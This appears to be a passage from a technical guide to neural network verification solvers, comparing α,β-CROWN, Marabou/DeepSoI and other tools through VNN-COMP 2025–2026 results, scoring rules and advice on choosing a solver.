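A linear program with the same constraints would also give −0.5. In this small network, the solver could impose the split by cutting the input range to x ≥ 0. In a deeper network, the split is on a hidden neuron, and a range for each input generally cannot express it. α,β-CROWN therefore gives each split its own β and adjusts all the α's and β's by gradient ascent.

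Bound propagation is faster because one graphics processor can handle many subproblems at once. It also extends to convolutions, transformers and smooth activation functions. But a few steps of gradient ascent may give a looser bound than the linear program's optimum, and the batch has to fit in the graphics processor's memory. Bound propagation also doesn't produce a relaxed solution for DeepSoI to work from.

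The two kinds of solver overlap. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can tighten the bounds with α-CROWN and then pass a mixed-integer encoding to Gurobi.

### An indirect comparison with Marabou

The SafeNLP benchmark allows a rough comparison between Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Its networks classify sentences and have only 128 hidden ReLUs. In Davis and Wu's tests, Marabou with their additions solved 841 of 1,076 queries within a limit of 20 minutes per query and timed out on the rest. At the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 queries within a limit of 20 seconds per query.

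The solvers ran on different machines, and α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor as well as 32 virtual processor cores. But the time limits differ by a factor of 60, and the networks are very small. So α,β-CROWN's advantage extends to networks small enough for linear programming. The comparison does not isolate the effect of DeepSoI, because the two solvers also differ in how they split, tighten bounds and look for counterexamples.

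### The competition's rules

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same networks and queries, and each team chooses among machines that cost the same to rent. In 2025 and 2026, one option had 64 virtual cores and no graphics processor, while another had 32 virtual cores and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Teams also choose their tools' settings, so the results show what experts can get from a tool, and a newcomer may do worse.

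A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Timeouts earn nothing, and speed earns no bonus. The best tool on each benchmark then scores 100 and the others score in proportion to their points, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080. The regular track consists of the benchmarks that at least half of the participants vote for, and the extended track consists of the rest.

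The 2026 rules also changed how organisers treat borderline counterexamples. The input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses the bad region by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers cannot use that counterexample to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer.

### The 2025 and 2026 results

Eight teams entered the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. One team withdrew during the evaluation, and Kaulen and colleagues ranked the other seven. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

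In July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and the extended track had 6 with 245. The table shows regular-track results from Ladner and colleagues. The maximum score was 2,400.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Score in 2026 | SAT answers | UNSAT answers | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 1,161 | 1,947 | 0 |
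| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,093 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 1,725.5 | 998 | 1,639 | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 963 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 4 | 1,055.5 | 898 | 878 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 1,022 | 1,026 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 1,045 | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 1,007 | 544 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 | 759 | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 6 | 489.3 | 695 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 450.8 | 355 | 204 | 2 |
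| Agate | – | 0 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries and had the top score, alone or tied, on 21 of the 24 benchmarks. It also got the full 600 points on the extended track, where Vibecheck got 574 and PyRAT 478.

Vibecheck came close to winning in its first year. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. The solver combines known techniques, including bound propagation, mixed-integer solving and a search run on a graphics processor. The organisers found no incorrect answers from it.

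Marabou has no place or score in either year, so there are no competition settings to examine and no competition results for DeepSoI. The Marabou team proposed one of the benchmarks, which uses digit images distorted by a generative network. Six tools solved all 72 of its queries in 2026. Haoze Wu, the lead author of the DeepSoI paper, co-authored both competition reports.

### Reading past the overall score

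Tools that support more kinds of network can earn a higher overall score. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. On those 11, it scored 1,000.5 and PyRAT about 995, although PyRAT finished four places higher overall. For an ordinary ReLU network, results on the most similar benchmarks are therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

Because of penalties, a score can also understate how many queries a tool solved. NeuralSAT answered 963 SafeNLP queries correctly, but 86 incorrect results reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Agate placed last largely because of a bug in the step that writes out counterexamples, which its developer has since fixed.

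Undetected errors are a bigger problem. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported UNSAT on all 200 queries and received the top score, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The benchmark's creators had removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks. It may have an unusually good method for these networks, but its 200 answers need a separate check before anyone relies on them.

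### Which networks are within reach in 2026

The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on benchmarks of very different sizes. Parameters are a network's weights and biases. The time limits are averages per query.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit (seconds) | SAT | UNSAT | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (SafeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 | 662 | 418 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 | 47 | 139 | 186 |
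| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 | 0 | 123 | 200 |
| Fully connected image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 30 | 127 | 25 | 180 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 | 36 | 0 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 33 | 127 | 200 |
| TinyImageNet residual network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 | 38 | 139 | 200 |
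| Image generators with a checking network | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 1,030 | 12 | 8 | 21 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

Verifying the aircraft networks is now routine. Three tools solved all 186 queries, including the kinds on which Reluplex timed out in 2017. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, which has 138 million parameters.

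Parameter counts don't predict difficulty well, however. Some of the VGG-16 queries change only one pixel, which leaves most ReLUs stable, and the image generators have only five inputs. The vision transformers are much smaller, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 queries undecided. No tool proved any property of the binarised traffic-sign networks, which replace ReLUs with a function that outputs only −1 or 1.

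A network's training affects how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. The CIFAR-100 networks were easier to verify partly because they were trained using CROWN's bounds. In the 2022 test, by contrast, DeepSoI solved only 35 of 90 queries on an MNIST network with 1,536 ReLUs, with an hour for each query. The success rates also depend on how the queries were chosen. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes queries that plain CROWN could already prove, so the share solved would be higher for randomly chosen images.

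A larger experiment in the 2026 report avoids that selection. It ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six convolutional networks trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Only 5% of the 60,000 queries timed out, but the share varied from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks.

Timeouts can affect how robust one network appears relative to another. The network with the most timeouts classifies 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a narrower network trained for the same ε classifies 83.5%. Yet α,β-CROWN certified only 60.3% of images for the wider network and 66.0% for the narrower one. The wider network may be less robust, but it also has enough extra timeouts to account for the whole difference.

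### Matching the solver to the job

For small networks that need proofs, α,β-CROWN is the best first choice if an UNSAT answer is enough and a GPU is available. PyRAT is a good second opinion on aircraft-style networks, and its developers say its bounds account for rounding errors when it runs on a CPU. If someone else must be able to check the proof, Marabou is the better choice because it can record certificates, although it will probably be slower.

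For users without a graphics processor, the 2022 results suggest trying a mixed-integer solver with good starting bounds on networks of up to roughly 1,000 ReLUs, and DeepSoI on larger ones. This threshold is not sharp, so it is worth trying both on a few queries. nnenum is another option on ordinary processors. In 2026 it solved 183 of the 186 aircraft queries, but it also had one incorrect result on that benchmark and 54 on SafeNLP.

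On large image networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solve considerably more queries than the other tools. On the CIFAR-100 networks they solved 160 and 158 of 200 queries, while NeuralSAT solved 137 and PyRAT 119. NeuralSAT may still suit someone who does not want to adjust settings, since its developers don't tune it for individual benchmarks. If all of these tools time out on most queries, retraining the network to be verifiable will probably help more than trying another solver.

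**For queries that are probably SAT**, an attack should come first. In 2026, SuperSimple, which runs a gradient attack and bound propagation but never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total. Its 544 UNSAT answers were only 27% of α,β-CROWN's. DeepSoI is worth trying on the queries the attack doesn't solve, preferably with several random seeds at once. The advantage it showed on satisfiable queries in 2022 may be smaller after an attack, because the attack would already have found many of the same counterexamples.

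**Many related queries.** Marabou can reuse conflicts between queries, but this less than doubled its average speed in the tests described earlier. That gain is too small to make up for a much slower solver, so it makes sense to time a few queries in α,β-CROWN first. In the competition, start-up took 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN and 0.9 for nnenum. Over 1,000 separate runs, α,β-CROWN would spend more than an hour and a half starting up. Keeping the network loaded between queries would avoid most of this.

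**Activation functions other than ReLU.** DeepSoI's error function extends to other piecewise-linear functions, such as leaky ReLU and max, because each has a finite number of linear pieces. Smooth functions such as sigmoid have no such pieces, so they need a different method, and α,β-CROWN is the natural choice. In 2026 it solved 68 of 69 queries about power-grid networks that combine ReLUs with sigmoids, squares and trigonometric functions, while Vibecheck solved 66, NeuralSAT 48 and PyRAT 40.
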